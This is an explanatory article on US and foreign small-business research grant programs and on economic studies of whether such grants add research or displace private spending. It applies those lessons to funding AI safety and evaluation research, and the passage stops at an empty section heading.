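# What Government Small-Business Research Programs Teach About Funding AI Safety Research

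## Small-business research programs and the question of additional research

Small-business research programs are government schemes that pay small companies to do research and development. The best known is the US Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which Congress set up in 1982 and many other governments have since copied. The government takes no shares in the companies, and they usually keep the rights to their inventions, so the public's return has to come from the research itself. That return depends on whether the company would have done the work without the grant, and the government cannot tell this from an application.

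Funders naturally favor companies with a proven team and a promising design, but those companies can also find money elsewhere. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, describes the problem in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. A program that backs only the "best projects" probably wastes public money, because private investors would have paid for them anyway, while projects in a program that backs only poor ones may fail despite the help. Public offices and foundations that fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety face the same difficulty, with a much shorter record to learn from.

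### How SBIR works

According to *Small Business Research Programs* (Gallo, 2022), Congress passed the 1982 law because it held that small firms were the nation's main source of significant innovations, yet large businesses, universities and federal laboratories did the vast majority of federally funded research. The program's four aims were to stimulate innovation, use small businesses to meet the government's own research needs, encourage socially and economically disadvantaged people to take part in technological innovation, and bring more federally funded research to market. None of these is quite the same as increasing the total amount of research. An agency could meet the second aim by moving contracts from large firms to small ones, without changing the national total.

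Federal agencies fund SBIR from their research budgets rather than from a separate appropriation. Every agency with at least $100 million a year for "extramural" research, meaning research by people outside the government, must set aside 3.2% of that money for small firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies run programs on these terms, including the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, NASA, and the National Science Foundation. The set-aside leaves less money for other recipients of federal research funding, and universities have historically opposed raising the percentage, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*. Evaluating the whole program, as opposed to a single grant, therefore requires counting the research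 that this money would otherwise have funded.

Each agency chooses its own topics and winners, while the Small Business Administration coordinates and writes the common rules. Agencies publish calls for proposals at least once a year, and most must announce their choices within 90 days of the application deadline. Applying can take one or two employees of a small company two months of full-time work, according to Howell (2019) in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*. In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2019, agencies accepted 19% of proposals for the small first award and 59% for the larger second one, according to Gallo.

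SBIR projects have three phases. Phase I funds six to twelve months of work to find out whether an idea is feasible, and the Small Business Administration gives the usual range as $50,000 to $275,000. Phase II funds about two years of development, at $750,000 to $1.8 million, and with a few exceptions only Phase I winners may apply for it. Phase III is commercialization, which SBIR does not fund, so the firm has to find customers, investors or other federal money. Agencies can exceed these ranges, but they need permission to go above a ceiling, which in October 2024 was $314,363 for Phase I and $2,095,748 for Phase II, according to the Small Business Administration's *About SBIR and STTR*.

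Average awards are well below those ceilings. *INNOVATE SBIR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports 2,927 new Phase I awards in fiscal 2022 worth $630 million, or roughly $215,000 each, and 2,344 new Phase II awards worth $3.14 billion, or roughly $1.34 million each. Phase II accounted for less than half of the new awards but about five-sixths of the money.

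The government takes no shares in the companies it funds and no ownership of their inventions, and firms do not ordinarily have to add their own money. The applicant must be a for-profit US business with no more than 500 employees, and Americans must own most of it, though agencies may spend a limited part of the money on firms that investment funds control. The lead researcher's main job must be at the firm. Universities and nonprofit organizations cannot apply themselves.

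Congress created Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), a sister program to Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), in 1992 to help university and federal research reach the market. Agencies with outside research budgets of $1 billion or more must put 0.45% into it, and six agencies do. A small firm applies together with a research institution, usually a university. The firm must do at least 40% of the work and the institution at least 30%, and the two must agree beforehand on who owns the results. The lead researcher may stay on the university's payroll.

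### Size and legal standing

Agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662 million to STTR awards in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counts 6,307 new awards under the two programs in fiscal 2023, worth $4.5 billion. That total is not comparable with the 2022 figures because the audit covers only new awards. The Defense Department made just over half of the new awards by value, and Health and Human Services made about 30%. Since 1982 the two programs have put more than $81 billion into over 34,000 companies, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law*.

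Congress has only ever renewed SBIR for a few years at a time, and the program's authority lapsed on September 30, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), firms with existing awards kept working, but agencies stopped publishing calls and suspended the selection and funding of new awards. Congress was divided over reform. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate's small-business committee, wanted tighter rules on foreign ties and on firms that win many awards. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted a one-year extension without changes while talks continued. President Trump signed a compromise on April 13, 2026. It renews SBIR and STTR through September 30, 2031 at the same set-aside percentages. Among other changes, it requires agencies to limit how many proposals a firm may submit and allows awards of up to $30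 million.

Those six months were a crude test of what the firms would do without the program. Erin Neal, who represents winners of defense and NASA awards in Washington, told Zhang that her clients were "running on fumes" and that other federal money often goes to technology nearer completion than theirs. If Neal is right, these companies had no private investors to turn to, and the awards were not replacing money from elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because Neal's job is to argue for these firms, and a company can depend entirely on SBIR without doing research that anybody needs.

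### Programs modeled on SBIR

At least 20 countries have started programs modeled on SBIR since the mid-1990s, according to *Support programs for innovative small businesses gain traction as R&D policy*, an article in *Pesquisa FAPESP*, the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation. *The Globalization of the U.S. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program*, a special issue of *Annals of Science and Technology Policy*, traces their spread from Turkey in 1995 through Brazil, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom to New Zealand in 2012.

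Few of the countries that adopted the American model copied it exactly. Britain lets larger firms compete, and they have taken about a quarter of the budget. India's program, which mostly funds biotechnology startups, collects a 5% royalty on net sales of anything the grant helped develop. Germany limits firms to one award every three years unless they are very small or young. These choices affect who applies. The British rule admits companies that probably have their own money, while a royalty might deter a firm that could easily finance the project another way.

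Among the imitators, the European Union's SME Instrument (for small and medium-sized enterprises) provides the most useful evidence. The EU started it in 2014 with about €3 billion to spend by 2020. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) describes grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million that covered 70% of a project's eligible costs. Firms had to find the rest, which SBIR does not normally require. They could also apply for the large grant without first winning a small one. Between 2014 and 2017, 14,904 applications led to 719 grants, fewer than one in twenty. The EU has since renamed the program the EIC Accelerator, as the same economists note in a VoxEU column.

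### Two reasons to pay for private research

Why should a government pay a private company to do research at all? Economists usually give two reasons, and they point to different applicants.

A spillover is the benefit from research that goes to people other than those who did it or paid for it. Competitors learn from a patent, engineers take what they know to their next employer, and customers get a product worth more to them than its price. A company choosing projects counts only its own return. Suppose a project costs $500,000 and will bring the company $400,000 and other people $300,000. The total benefit exceeds the cost by $200,000, but the company would lose $100,000, so it doesn't start the project. If *C* is the cost, *P* the company's own return and *S* the spillover, the company goes ahead when *P* > *C*, whereas society gains whenever *P* + *S* > *C*. The spillover argument supports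 a grant when *P* < *C* < *P* + *S*, and the smallest grant that would change the company's decision is a little more than *C* − *P*, which is $100,000 here.

On this reasoning, a funder should look for work that is worth a lot to others but too little to the company for it to do the work without a grant. Large spillovers are not enough. If the company's own return in the example were $600,000 and the spillover stayed the same, the company would do the project anyway. The applicant's wealth doesn't matter either, since a rich corporation has the same reason as a startup to pass over an unprofitable project.

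Some evidence suggests that the spillovers are large. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes recent reviews of the programs by the US National Academies. It includes an estimate that for every patent by a firm with an SBIR or STTR award from the Energy Department, other firms and inventors produce three more that build on the spillovers. About 60% of the benefit stays in the United States. The article's three writers took part in the reviews and warmly support the programs. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because much useful knowledge is never patented.

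The other reason is the financing constraint. A firm has a worthwhile project but cannot raise money for it, because outsiders cannot judge it or because the firm has nothing to pledge. Howell gives the example of new energy technology, where investors find it extremely hard to check the claims and young companies seldom own anything a lender would accept as security. Suppose the $500,000 project would now return $600,000 to the company, making it worth doing for the company's own benefit. The company has only $100,000 in the bank, and an investor cannot tell its design from ten others that will fail. A large manufacturer with the same project would pay for it out of profits.

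A funder should look for young, small firms with good projects and poor access to money, and should expect the case for a grant to weaken once a firm has customers and backers. Such firms are hard to identify because bad projects also fail to attract investors. A grant program improves on the market only if its reviewers can see something that investors cannot, or if it funds a first experiment that shows whether the project is good.

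The two reasons can conflict within one program. When SBIR agencies choose Phase II winners, the law requires them to count funding commitments from private investors as a sign of commercial potential. This is a sensible way to forecast sales, but a firm that already has investors lined up is less likely to be short of money. NBER adds that private backers have an incentive to choose projects with fewer spillovers.

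### Additional research and displacement

Additional research is research that would not have happened without a grant. Economists call this additionality. The opposite is displacement, or crowding out, in which the grant replaces money that the recipient or someone else would have spent on the same work. Both terms compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant.

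Suppose a firm plans to spend $500,000 of its own on a project next year, and then receives a $500,000 grant for it.

| Firm's total spending with the grant | Additional spending | Money displaced |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| $750,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

Additional spending is total spending with the grant minus the counterfactual, which is $500,000 in every row. Displacement is the part of the grant that doesn't add to total spending. If the grant attracts an investor, the total can exceed $1 million, and additional spending is then larger than the grant.

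In the first row, the firm did the project it promised and has receipts for every dollar, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. Its own $500,000 is now free for something else, such as other research or a dividend. The receipts would be the same if the firm had planned to spend nothing without the grant, in which case the grant would have added $500,000 of research. The firm's application may not settle which case applies, because a firm has reason to understate its own plans when it applies. Critics of these subsidies have long argued that cases like the first row are common. Howell, who reviews the dispute, adds that economists have had trouble settling it because they rarely have a trustworthy counterfactual for comparison.

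A grant may displace money from someone other than the recipient, such as an investor or charity that was about to fund the project. Some grants also mainly make research happen sooner, as when a firm does work now that it would otherwise have done in two years. How much that matters depends on how quickly the results go out of date.

A funder also wants results, and more spending doesn't guarantee them. A firm may spend the full $1 million and learn no more than it would have for $500,000, because it raised salaries, bought better equipment than the problem needed, or chose a second line of work that failed. It may also hire its extra researchers away from another group doing equally useful work, in which case the firm's output rises but the field's hardly does. Conversely, a grant can improve results without raising total spending if it lets the firm attempt a riskier design it would otherwise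 have avoided.

For this reason, careful studies measure the two separately. Santoleri and colleagues track both what European firms invested after a grant and what patents they filed, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Howell points out that even so, nobody can tie a firm's patents to the specific research its SBIR money funded. A study can show that winning an award changed a firm's patenting without showing which spending or project was responsible.

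### Alignment research and evaluation tools

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It includes training methods, techniques for inspecting what happens inside a system, and ways for people to supervise systems that work faster than anyone can check. Evaluation tools are the tests, software and test environments that measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves, such as a simulated company network in which testers see whether a model can break in. Large AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own teams for both, as do nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups, and startups that sell testing or inspection software.

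A funder of AI safety research has good reason to study SBIR, because applicants are often small and their work is hard for outsiders to judge. The spillover argument applies with some force, since a reliable method for catching a deceptive AI system would benefit every developer and the public far beyond what its inventor could charge for it. The financing constraint varies by applicant. A new nonprofit with no product to sell depends mostly on donations, while a large developer can pay for almost any safety project it wants, so the question for a funder is whether the developer wants the project enough to pay for it.

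SBIR excludes nonprofits and large companies, which do much of the AI safety research. Economists also judge its results by patents, sales and venture capital, whereas alignment researchers mostly publish papers and free software. The size of SBIR's effects may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of AI safety grants, but the distinction between added and displaced research still applies. If a developer must build a certain test before it can release its next product, a grant for that test pays for work the developer would have done anyway, however good the test turns out to be.

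## How to tell whether a grant added research: the first SBIR studies

Congress at first judged SBIR by what the winners sold. For *Federal Research* (1992), its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), sent questionnaires to companies with Phase II awards from fiscal years 1984 to 1987. GAO calculated that by July 1991 the program had led to about $1.1 billion in sales and further development money. Representative John LaFalce, one of SBIR's leading supporters, compared a figure like this with the roughly $1 billion the government had spent and called the program "productive beyond anybody's expectations."

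The $1.1 billion is what the companies sold and raised with the awards. To find the awards' effect, one has to subtract what the same companies would have sold and raised without them. The effect would be $200 million if that amount was $900 million, and zero if it was $1.1 billion. GAO surveyed only winners, so it could not estimate that amount. In 1998 GAO was still relying on the same survey, along with a similar one of Defense Department winners.

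Evaluators asked winners what they would have done without the money, according to Lerner and Kegler's literature review, *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, but many winners had a stake in the answer. Executives of small technology companies had organized to lobby for SBIR's renewal. Wallsten points out in *The R&D Boondoggle*, a magazine article about his own research, that a company that hopes for another award has no reason to admit that it didn't need the last one. Of the 513 companies he studied, 61 won more than ten awards each in three years. By 1998, 24 companies had won more than 100 each, and Foster-Miller had won almost 600.

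Some drug and biotechnology companies with very successful products had the opposite motive, to play down the government's part, because reporters and members of Congress were attacking such companies for profiting from research that the National Institutes of Health had paid for. Even an honest executive may not know whether a grant was necessary if the product also drew on savings, an investor and two other grants. A foundation that asks alignment researchers whether they needed its money will face all of these problems, though overstatement is probably the bigger worry because a nonprofit that depends on donations will want to apply again.

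Counting successes can also make a program worse. Defense Department projects reached the market less often than those of other agencies, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department should put more emphasis on commercialization. Wallsten replied that a manager could easily raise the rate by backing less risky projects, which companies are most likely to fund on their own. If a funder of evaluation tools counted how many AI developers adopted them, it would also reward managers for choosing such projects.

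### Lerner: winners against similar companies

One fix is to compare winners with companies that didn't win. In *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, Lerner (1996) followed 541 companies that won Phase II awards in the program's first three rounds and 594 that did not. Of those 594, 294 had won only the small Phase I award and 300 had won nothing. Lerner chose the 300 from a directory of technology companies, picking for each of 300 winners the company in the same line of business with the closest number of employees. He then measured how jobs and sales changed from the end of 1985 to the end of 1995.

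The winners added an average of 26 jobs each, and the comparison companies added 5. Average sales rose by about $5 million for the winners and $2 million for the comparison companies. But a few companies raised these averages a lot. The median winner lost one job over the decade, and the median comparison company lost two. At the 90th percentile, the winner added 66 jobs and the comparison company added 31. Most winners stayed small or shrank, much as they might have done without the grant, and a minority grew a lot.

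The growth also depended on where the company was. Lerner sorted the companies by whether any business in their zip code had received early-stage venture capital (money professional investors put into young companies in return for shares) between 1983 and 1985.

| Average change in jobs, 1985–1995 | Phase II winners | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Zip codes with early-stage venture capital | +47 | −5 |
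| Other zip codes | +13 | +10 |

In the places without venture capital, the difference of three jobs could easily be due to chance. Lerner concluded that public money complements private investment and does little where there are no private investors. That weakens the case for using grants to make up for a local shortage of investors. But venture capitalists go where the promising technology is, so the technology may explain the result better than the investors do. David, Hall and Toole (1999) object in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* that Lerner's method cannot separate easier access to money from better technical opportunities, such as those in biotechnology and software at the time.

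In the published version of his study, Lerner (1999) reports that multiple awards did not improve performance. The winners in his sample averaged 2.8 Phase II awards each, and one had 30. One explanation is a certification effect, in which companies benefit from the signal of having won rather than from the money. Investors and customers learn from a first award that government experts thought well of the technology, but they learn little more from a fifth. Companies evidently thought the signal worth advertising, because Lerner found at least 103 press releases about SBIR awards in a single year. A less flattering explanation comes from Lerner and Kegler's account of case studies of another federal technology program, where underachieving companies often held research grants from many government sources and drifted from one contract to the next.

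Lerner tested whether the awards caused the growth or agencies had picked companies that were going to grow anyway. Only 12% of Phase I applicants won, so if the agencies were good at spotting strong companies, the Phase I winners should have outgrown the companies with no award. They hardly did, adding 6.2 jobs against 4.2. He took this as a sign that the larger sum of money in Phase II mattered.

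The test is weaker than it looks because agencies funded only about half of the companies that applied for Phase II, after seeing what each had done in Phase I. Companies that won only a Phase I award had either been rejected for Phase II or not applied. If the reviewers had any skill, the best companies had already left this group, so selection alone would produce its slow growth. Lerner acknowledges that selection remains a possible explanation.

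Comparing a grant winner with a company of the same industry and size can still mislead, because the two may differ in ways no directory records. The winner was ambitious enough to write a proposal and good enough to have it funded. A National Academies committee faced this problem when it studied SBIR awards at the National Institutes of Health. It estimated the effect of funding a company's first application, then repeated the estimate with comparison groups increasingly similar to the funded companies, and the estimated effect shrank each time.

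Lerner also measured jobs and sales rather than research. A company can double its sales without doing any more research, and if it takes the new sales from a competitor, the public gains little.

### Wallsten: what happened to the companies' own spending

Scott Wallsten, an economist then at Stanford, looked at research spending directly in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000). He studied companies involved in SBIR between 1990 and 1992, including applicants that the agencies had rejected for Phase II. He asked whether the awards raised research spending or whether companies that already did a lot of research won more awards, since both would produce the same correlation between awards and spending.

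To separate them, Wallsten needed an instrumental variable, something that changed a company's chance of winning but had nothing to do with how good or ambitious the company was. He used the total SBIR budgets of the agencies from which each company could win awards. An agency must spend its whole SBIR budget, so a company that makes sonar, which an agency with a large budget buys, has a better chance of winning than an equally good company that makes classroom software, for which the likely agency has little money.

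The calculation then has two steps, which can be shown with invented numbers. First, compare companies facing large budgets with companies facing small ones, and find that the large-budget companies win half an award more on average. Next, compare their own research spending, and find that the large-budget companies spend $265,000 less. If the budget affects spending only through the awards, the effect of one award is

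−$265,000 ÷ 0.5 = −$530,000.

Wallsten's actual method estimated both steps together and took account of each company's age, size and earlier patents, but the logic is the same.

He looked at employment first. In a simple comparison, each award was associated with about 2% more employees in 1993, after controlling for 1991 employment. When he used the agency budgets, the estimate fell to about 1%, which he could not distinguish from zero. He interpreted this as larger companies winning more awards, rather than awards making companies larger.

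Wallsten estimated that each award reduced the company's own research spending by $530,495, at a time when a Phase II award was worth about $500,000. A company that had planned to spend $2 million of its own money would instead spend about $1.47 million, plus $500,000 from the government, for a total of $1.97 million. The public has paid half a million dollars, and the total amount of research is, if anything, slightly lower. This is complete displacement, which Wallsten described as dollar for dollar.

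### How far to trust the $530,000

The employment estimate used 481 companies, but the spending estimate used only 81. Private companies don't have to reveal their research budgets, so Wallsten could include only publicly traded companies in the spending estimate.

With so few companies the estimate is imprecise. Wallsten reports a t-statistic of 2.30, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about $231,000. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side, from a cut of roughly $78,000 to one of $983,000. For the company that planned to spend $2 million, the possibilities look like this:

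| Cut in own spending per award | Total research with a $500,000 award | Research added |
|---|---|---|
| $78,000 | $2,422,000 | $422,000 |
| $530,000 | $1,970,000 | −$30,000 |
| $983,000 | $1,517,000 | −$483,000 |

The data make it unlikely that the awards displaced nothing, but they don't rule out that 84 cents of every dollar went to additional research. The estimate of dollar-for-dollar displacement is the middle of a very wide range, which people who quote it seldom mention.

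Wallsten measured spending in one year, 1992, but a Phase II award pays for about two years of work, so a company would receive perhaps $250,000 of it in a year. Taken literally, his estimate implies that companies cut their own research by about twice the grant money coming in, which is hard to explain as simple substitution. The true figure may lie toward the smaller end, or something besides the awards may have been pushing spending down.

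A bigger limitation is that the 81 companies were all publicly traded, while only about 2% of the winners in Lerner's sample were public when they first won a Phase I award. A public company can sell more shares or borrow against its reputation, so it is much less likely to face a financing constraint, and one would expect it to use the grant in place of its own money. David and colleagues therefore limit Wallsten's finding to publicly owned recipients. For a funder of AI safety research, the 81 companies resemble an established developer more than a three-person startup, so Wallsten's result is a reason to be suspicious of grants to established developers but not much of a reason to refuse them to small startups.

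The budget instrument clearly predicts awards. For it to be valid, agency budgets must also not affect a company's research spending except through those awards. This condition is harder to meet, and there are two reasons to doubt that it holds.

Because SBIR takes a fixed share of an agency's outside research budget, agencies with large SBIR budgets also had a lot of money for ordinary research contracts. The companies with the most SBIR money available to them would often have been those that hoped to sell to the Defense Department. In 1992 the Cold War had just ended and the military was cutting back. A defense supplier might well have reduced its own research because it expected fewer orders, and under Wallsten's method that reduction would have looked like an effect of the SBIR awards. His spending equation controlled for each company's 1990 research spending, which helps, but not for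 its industry.

The opposite bias is also possible. David and colleagues warn that a scientific advance can draw government and private money into the same field at once. If agencies with growing budgets worked in fields where companies were also eager to invest, private spending would be higher than the awards alone could explain, and the true displacement would be greater than Wallsten estimated. Data from 81 companies can't establish which bias is larger.

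To get better evidence, Wallsten urged agencies to publish the names of unsuccessful applicants so that economists could compare winners with near-winners, as Howell later did for Energy Department grants. He also backed a proposal to choose a few awards at random.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lerner found that grant winners grew, and Wallsten found that they did no more research. Both could be right, because the two studies measured different things in different companies at different times.

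The first difference is between raising a company's research spending this year and helping it survive. Lerner and Kegler argue that a small technology company often consists of one key scientist and a team, and that extra money may not make the team work any faster. A sensible manager would use the money to make the company's cash last longer. Suppose a company has $1 million and spends $500,000 a year on research, so it can last two years. If it receives a $500,000 grant and spends that first, its spending from its own funds in the first year falls from $500,000 to zero. Wallsten's measure would show complete displacement. But the company does three years of research instead of two, so the whole grant has added research.

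This argument deserves a lot of weight for startups and small nonprofits, including those in AI safety, because an extra year of funding often determines whether their teams stay together. It applies less to Wallsten's 81 companies, most of which were presumably not about to run out of money.

The studies also cover different dates. Lerner's winners received their awards in the mid-1980s, when venture capital was scarce. The total pool of venture capital grew from $11.8 billion at the end of 1983 to $38.9 billion at the end of 1992, in 1994 dollars. Lerner suggested that the financing constraints of the early 1980s might have since disappeared. The same program could therefore have added research in 1984 but displaced it in 1991.

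Wallsten's results on jobs, where the two studies overlap, give some reason to discount Lerner's. In both studies, a plain comparison shows winners employing more people, but in Wallsten's data most of that relationship is statistically indistinguishable from noise after correcting for selection. However, Wallsten looked two years ahead and Lerner ten, and much of Lerner's effect came from a minority of companies that grew a great deal, which may take longer than two years. Selection therefore probably explains part of Lerner's gap, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

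### What the wider literature found

SBIR is one program among many, and by the late 1990s economists had been studying public money and private research for over 35 years. David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results. Eleven reported displacement overall. The split depended heavily on what the economists had compared:

| Level of the study | Results showing displacement | Total results |
|---|---|---|
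| Individual companies, or parts of them | 9 | 19 |
| Whole industries or countries | 2 | 14 |

The industry and country studies look more encouraging than they should. A promising new technology attracts public and private money to the same industry, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. When the government pays for more research, it also bids up scientists' wages, so private companies spend more to employ the same number of people without doing more research. This could easily happen in alignment research, where a large new fund would compete for a small number of experienced people.

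The three economists refused to calculate an average because they thought the programs studied were too different to have a single effect. Dimos and Pugh took the opposite view in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016) and combined 52 company-level studies published since 2000, using a statistical method for explaining why estimates differ. Becker's *The impact of policy support on firms’ innovation outcomes and business performance* (2019) reports that Dimos and Pugh rejected displacement but found no evidence of additionality.

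The apparent contradiction disappears if "additionality" here means private spending on top of the grant. In that case, companies on average neither cut nor raised their own budgets, and a grant increased research spending by about the amount of the grant. That would be a good result for most funders.

The effects behind the average also vary widely. Ugur and Trushin note that more than 40% of the estimates in Dimos and Pugh's collection show either displacement or no effect. Becker reports that newer studies, which correct better for how governments select companies, have generally moved away from the older finding of displacement. She also finds substantial evidence that subsidies add most at small companies, which are more likely to be short of finance. Together with Wallsten's findings on 81 public companies, this suggests it is more useful to ask which companies' research a grant adds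 to than to look only at the average, which includes companies at both extremes.

Selection remains a problem. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, compare SBIR companies with venture-backed ones, using a new dataset of 10,603 businesses. They warn that the differences reflect an unknown mix of what the money did and which companies sought it. They also think economists have focused too much on who invents, and should ask whether SBIR changes *what* gets invented. This question matters a good deal to AI safety funders, because a grant that moves a capable team from a product feature to a test for deceptive behavior may be worth making even if the team's total research spending stays the same.

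### Defense research

The best evidence that public money can draw in private money comes from military research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used records for 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and a separate set of French companies from 1980 to 2015. Like Wallsten, they needed changes in public funding that were unrelated to the companies' own plans. They took each country's total defense research budget, which rises and falls with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and multiplied it by the share that each industry usually receives. When a country rearms, aerospace gets much more research money and textiles get hardly any more, regardless of how promising either industry looks that year.

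This is an important improvement on Wallsten's instrument. The economists had many years of data, so they could compare an industry with itself over time and control for changes that affected that industry everywhere. Wallsten compared different companies over a short period, when the effect of military cutbacks could easily be confused with the effect of the awards.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research. In an industry where the government and companies each spend $100 million on research, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $5 million to $6 million. The paper estimates that $3.03 billion of public defense research in American aerospace in 2002 produced $1.95 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar. By these estimates, public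 funding increased private research instead of displacing it.

Moretti and colleagues suggest several ways public funding could increase private research. It may pay for a laboratory or skills that a company then uses in other projects, making work profitable that wasn't worth starting before. For example, a startup that uses a grant to build a simulated company network for testing AI systems could reuse the network for paying customers. The money may also let companies do research they couldn't otherwise finance, or one company's discoveries may prompt others in the industry to do more research.

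This may not all carry over to grants. A war increases the demand for weapons as well as the research budget, and companies may spend more on research because they expect orders. The economists checked for this in several ways, such as accounting for other military spending, and concluded that it was not a major source of bias. They also cautioned that their results don't show that defense research is the best way to encourage innovation, since they did not compare it with other kinds of public research spending.

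Companies may still respond to military money largely because they expect a later sale. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) matched $5.9 trillion of American government contracts to publicly traded companies. It found that research contracts drew in private research spending because companies were investing to improve their chances of winning a lucrative purchase contract later. A grant normally offers no such prospect. A foundation that pays for an evaluation tool but does not plan to buy it, or to persuade anyone else to, should not count on 64 cents.

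## What comparisons at the award cutoff found

Howell got the list of rejected applicants that Wallsten had wanted from the Energy Department, as well as officials' rankings of them. She could use these confidential records only because she was an unpaid employee of the department. The rankings let her compare winners with firms that narrowly missed the same grant in the same competition. Economists call this kind of cutoff comparison a regression discontinuity design.

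### How a cutoff comparison works

The Energy Department holds many small competitions each year, on topics as narrow as solar-powered water desalination. Outside experts review each application for technical approach, cost-effectiveness and commercial prospects. Program officials then rank the applicants and send the list to a separate SBIR office, which decides how many awards to make. That number depends on budgets and on how many fundable applications the department received, and the officials don't know it when they rank the applicants. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards.

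Suppose ten firms apply and the office funds two. The second-ranked firm gets $150,000 and the third-ranked firm gets nothing, though it would have won too if the office had had a little more money. If the two firms are about equally good, the third shows roughly what would have happened to the second without the grant. One pair isn't enough evidence, because a firm can succeed or fail for many reasons, so Howell used data from 428 competitions.

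To pool them, she numbered the firms outward from the award line, so that the lowest-ranked winner is 1 and the highest-ranked loser is −1. In simple form, she then estimated this equation:

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *Award* + *f*(*Rank*) + *c* × *Y*₀ + *k* + error

*Y* is an outcome after the competition, such as the firm's number of patents, and *Y*₀ is the same measure beforehand. *Award* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. *f*(*Rank*) is a smooth curve that allows for better-ranked firms doing better even without a grant. *k* is a separate constant for each competition, so firms are compared with others that entered the same contest. The effect of the grant is *b*, the size of the jump in outcomes at the award cutoff. If the grants did nothing, outcomes might still improve gradually with rank, but *b* would be zero.

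These findings depend on firms just above and just below the cutoff being alike to begin with. *Financing Innovation*, the published version of Howell's research, compares the two groups. Before the competition, 9.1% of the firms just above the cutoff had raised venture capital, against 8.4% of those just below. The firms just above were 9.4 years old on average and had won 15.2 earlier SBIR awards, against 10.4 years and 14.2 awards for those just below. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

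The number of awards also varied between competitions, which provides another check. In competitions with one winner, the firm in first place was much more likely to raise venture capital later than the firm in second. In competitions with two winners, the first and second firms did equally well, and the drop came between second and third. Differences in quality probably wouldn't produce a gap that moves with the number of awards.

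Once Howell accounted for who won, a firm's rank barely predicted how it would do. This eases the worry that, with only 11 applicants, neighbors on the list might differ a lot. It also suggests that the reviewers couldn't tell which of these firms would succeed. Venture investors may be no better at it, since Howell cites research in which a well-regarded venture firm's own scores failed to predict which proposals would do well.

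The method's main limit is that its results apply only to firms near the cutoff. Because each competition makes only one or two awards, those firms are the strongest applicants. The comparison cannot show what would happen if a program tripled its budget and funded firms halfway down the ranking.

### The Energy Department's Phase I grants

Howell's data cover all 7,436 firms that applied to the department's fossil energy and renewable energy offices from 1983 to 2013. She had rankings only from 1995, which left 5,021 applications for the main estimates. The median firm was six years old, and 71% of firms applied only once.

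Howell (2014) found in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that a Phase I grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The estimated gain ranges from 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on how many firms on either side of the award cutoff she included. Most of the gain came within two years. If the grants had mainly replaced private money, winners should have raised no more of it than losers.

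The gain is proportionally large, but about four in five winners still raised no venture capital. A hundred grants cost $15 million and led to about nine more venture-backed firms, which is roughly $1.7 million per additional firm.

Winners might also have taken investors away from losers, and then the comparison would count the same money twice, as the winners' gain and the losers' loss. Venture firms prefer to invest near their offices, so Howell checked whether the gap was wider when winners and losers came from the same metropolitan area. It was 11.9 points, against 9.9 when they came from different areas, and the difference could be due to chance. She could not test whether winners drew money from firms that had never applied, so total investment in clean energy may not have risen.

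Howell weighted patents by later citations, and by that measure winners had about two and a half times as many as losers. Her 2019 report for the department calls this a 250% increase, but a ratio of 2.5 is a 150% increase. An alternative statistical model in the same report puts the gain at about 30%. Most of the firms had no patents and a few had a great many, so the estimate depends on how much weight the model gives to those few. Both models show a gain, and winners were 9 percentage points more likely to have any patents.

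The evidence on sales is weaker. Howell's contractors searched the internet and found that 63% of winners had sold a product at some point, against 52% of losers. Some of those sales may have happened before the firms applied. For the 2019 report, she and a Census Bureau economist matched about 70% of the firms to the bureau's confidential business records. Winning an award raised revenue by about 15% and employment by 19%, or 6.7 people on average.

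At the firms' average wage of about $64,000, those extra employees cost more than $400,000 a year. A single payment of $150,000 can't have covered that for long, so the money must have come mainly from customers, investors or later grants. Some of the apparent effect of the $150,000 may therefore come from the $1 million Phase II grants that some winners later received. But about half of the gain in jobs came within two years of the application, and Phase II money typically arrives about two and three years after the first award.

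Average wages rose by about 11%, and the founder's pay by perhaps 47%, though that figure is imprecise. Some of the increase may reflect better staff, and some may be higher pay for the same work.

Energy is also unusual because, as Howell notes, its startups need more capital and take longer to reach the market than the software and biotechnology companies that venture investors usually back. A company that makes software for testing AI systems can probably raise money more easily, so a grant might make less difference to it. Economists have since made the same kind of comparison for Air Force awards.

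### Which firms gained the most

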